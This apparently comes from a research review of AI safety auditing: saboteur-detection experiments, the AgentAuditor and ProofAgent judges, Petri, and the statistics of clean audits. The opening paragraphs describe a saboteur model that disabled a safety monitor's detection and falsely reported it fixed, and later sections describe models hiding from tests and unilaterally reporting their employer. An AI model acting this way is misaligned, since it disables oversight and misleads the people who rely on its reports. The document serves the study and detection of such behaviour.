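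Bowman correctly identified which of the five models were saboteurs. Someone guessing at random would have a 1 in 32 chance of doing this, and he also had direct evidence. One model, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, had made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and then reported the problem fixed. Bowman put the probability that a model was trying to harm the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

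On its own, the automated auditor identified only one of the three. Its scores and summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when the software combined thousands of transcripts. If ten of a model's 2,100 transcripts score 10 instead of 2, the average rises by only 0.04 points, although any one of the ten might be enough to stop a release. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

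The averages were also harder to use because training had left the harmless models more erratic than Anthropic's released models. All five models scored well above the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so comparing their averages with Sonnet 4.5's would have exposed the saboteurs but also raised suspicion about the two harmless models.

Treutlein and colleagues emphasise that these saboteurs were not trained to hide from an audit. A model that made its sabotage look like honest mistakes, or behaved well whenever it recognised a test, would be much harder to catch. Some of the saboteurs also admitted their goal in their private reasoning or after prefilling, possibly because of how the researchers trained them.

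### AgentAuditor and its memory of labelled cases

AgentAuditor reads a record of an agent's actions and labels it safe or unsafe, without talking to the agent. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AgentAuditor* as a way to give an ordinary judge something like a human expert's experience without further training.

AgentAuditor starts with a dataset of records. A language model tags each record with its setting, the risk involved and what the agent did. An algorithm then groups similar records and picks a typical one from each group, which leaves about a tenth of the dataset. For each typical record, the model receives the correct human label and writes reasoning that leads to it. To judge a new record, AgentAuditor finds the eight typical records with the most similar content and uses the tags to choose three of them. It puts these three, with their reasoning, into the judge's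 prompt.

Luo and colleagues tested the parts separately on R-Judge, an earlier benchmark for judges of agent safety. The judge was Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

| What the judge receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The new record only | 81.2% |
| Three random stored cases, with reasoning | 82.8% |
| Three similar cases, without reasoning | 83.3% |
| Three similar cases, with reasoning (the full system) | 96.1% |
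| The same, but without grouping records to choose which cases to store | 73.6% |

The judge might be copying the label of a near-identical case, because the stored cases come from the same dataset as the test records. The third row is evidence against this, as similar cases without reasoning added only two points. The choice of stored cases matters a lot, since a different choice made the judge do worse than with no help (last row). Storing cases from one benchmark and testing on another would show how well the method works on unfamiliar records.

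The comparison with the unaided judge also needs care, because AgentAuditor has human labels for a tenth of the dataset, which the judge lacks. Luo and colleagues exclude those records from the scoring, but the remaining labels follow the same conventions, so AgentAuditor may still have an advantage.

### What "human-level" means

Luo and colleagues built their own benchmark, ASSEBench, from 2,293 records of agents at work. The agents ran on Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were also among the judges, so self-preference could have affected some verdicts. Human experts labelled each record safe or unsafe and marked ambiguous cases.

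The claim of human-level accuracy is based on comparing AgentAuditor, using Gemini, with the average accuracy of a single human annotator. The researchers made this comparison on six datasets and say that AgentAuditor reached the human average on three. On R-Judge, AgentAuditor scored 96.1% and the annotators 95.7%. On AgentHarm, the scores were 99.4% and 99.3%, and on the security part of ASSEBench, they were 93.2% and 94.3%.

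Gemini was the best of ten base models on two of these three datasets that have published results for all ten. AgentAuditor's accuracy on the security records was 81.0% with Llama 3.1 8B. A tool that approves a few disastrous actions can also have the same accuracy as a person who objects to a few harmless ones.

The 1,476 safety records in ASSEBench are labeled under two standards, which differ on the ambiguous cases. The strict standard counts more of these cases as unsafe. The table gives each judge's accuracy under both.

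| Judge | Strict, alone | Lenient, alone | Strict, with AgentAuditor | Lenient, with AgentAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.5% | 74.1% | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.2% | 90.0% | 86.5% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 68.0% | 82.6% | 91.3% | 91.4% |

Without AgentAuditor, Claude was the best of the three models under the strict standard and the worst under the lenient one. With AgentAuditor, Gemini did equally well under both. For a developer with its own safety standard, about 150 labelled records could be enough to teach a judge that standard.

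It also limits what "human-level" can mean. Gemini's unaided accuracy differs by 14.6 points between the two standards, so if its verdicts were the same both times, at least 14.6% of the labels must have changed. AgentAuditor with Gemini disagrees with fewer than 9% of the labels under either standard, so the choice of standard matters more than AgentAuditor's remaining errors. Its accuracy measures how well it applies the labellers' standard, and someone still has to decide whether that standard is right.

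AgentAuditor scores in later papers are not always independent confirmation of these results. *DRAFT* (2026), which presents another method for agent safety, reports overall ASSEBench scores for AgentAuditor, including 91.50% with Gemini. That is exactly the average of Luo and colleagues' four published scores, weighted by the number of records. The same calculation reproduces the accuracy figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for ShieldAgent, a rival judge. These figures therefore summarize the original experiment rather than repeat it. An independent test would use new records from newer agents, labeled by people outside the original team.

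### A small judge compared with a large one

ProofAgent Harness puts an agent through a hostile 25-turn conversation and then grades it. Bousetouane (2026), whose company develops the system, describes and tests it in *ProofAgent Harness*. A planner chooses traps from a library, such as a made-up company policy or a false claim of authority, and another component plays the user. Three jurors then score the whole transcript from 0 to 10. One is told to be strict, one to be lenient and one to look for hidden weaknesses, and they reconsider a score if they disagree too much. All three are the same language model with different prompts, so they can easily miss the same problems.

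Bousetouane tested agents for four kinds of work, running each on GPT-5.5 and on Claude Opus 4.7. He scored them with a harness running on a large model and again with one running on Gemma 4B, which is small enough for a laptop. Seven of the eight pairs of scores differed by no more than 0.4 points.

The small version's average error, measured against the large one, was 0.48 points. Most of the scores were close together, so giving every agent 8.0 without testing it would have produced an average error of only 0.65. The small version's median error was much lower (0.2 points, compared with 0.7), but one large miss removed most of its advantage in average error.

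In that case, a customer-service agent wrote a short story in which an employee confirms a customer's card details. The small harness classified this as harmless fiction and scored the transcript 9.0. The large one classified it as a disclosure of protected information and scored it 6.6. Bousetouane concludes that the small version is suitable for routine checks but that important decisions need the large one.

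The experiment has no human labels or planted faults, so it can't show whether the large version is right either. In the four examples that Bousetouane describes in detail, both versions scored the same transcript, so their agreement is evidence about the small model's grading but not about its attacks. If the small model's questions are easy, both versions can give the agent's answers high scores.

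### Finding a fault, ranking models and clearing a model

Anthropic presents Petri as a quick way to find transcripts that deserve attention, and the saboteur experiment is good evidence for that use. The person reading a flagged transcript can see whether the model did something wrong, so a false alarm from the judge wastes only reading time. Anthropic also says that Petri is not primarily a benchmark and doesn't replace careful human review.

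A developer who finds a fault this way still needs to know whether it would occur outside the audit. Anthropic's work on whistleblowing shows how to investigate this. In Petri transcripts, some models had reported their fictional employer's wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative. The researchers then changed one element of the scenario at a time and found that models reported the company more often when they had more autonomy and when its leaders were involved in the wrongdoing. Some models reported it even when the supposed crime was dumping clean water into the ocean, which suggests that they were partly acting out a familiar story.

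Ranking models requires more evidence, because the judge's errors have to be similar for every model. The errors of Li's judges weren't similar across the programming agents they graded. To check whether those of Petri's judges are, people would have to label a random sample of transcripts from each model, including those the judge rated harmless. Evaluators would also need to show that the models are equally likely to recognise that they are being tested.

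The number of scenarios also limits how precise a ranking can be, no matter how many auditors and judges are used. If a model misbehaves in 11 of 111 scenarios, the 95% interval for its misbehavior rate is about 6% to 17%.

Declaring a model free of a fault is even harder, because the confidence a clean audit justifies depends on how often the audit detects faults that exist. Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden flaw, and an audit finds those flaws half the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance of a flaw drops only from 10% to 5.3%. If the audit found 95% of flaws, the chance would drop to about 0.6%.

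A developer can estimate this detection rate by planting flaws in models, provided it plants many kinds, uses several training methods, and trains some of the models to hide their flaws. It also needs to test harmless models to measure false alarms. An even better check would be to see whether the audit done before a release contained any sign of the faults that users discovered afterwards.

Even with a perfect judge, a test can miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in one conversation out of 1,000, there is a 57% chance that it won't do so in any of the 555 conversations in Petri's pilot, and a 12% chance that it won't in 2,100. If 2,100 independent conversations show no misbehaviour, the true rate could still be as high as 0.14%, or 1,400 per million. That limit applies to real use only if the scenarios resemble it and the model behaves the same way in both.
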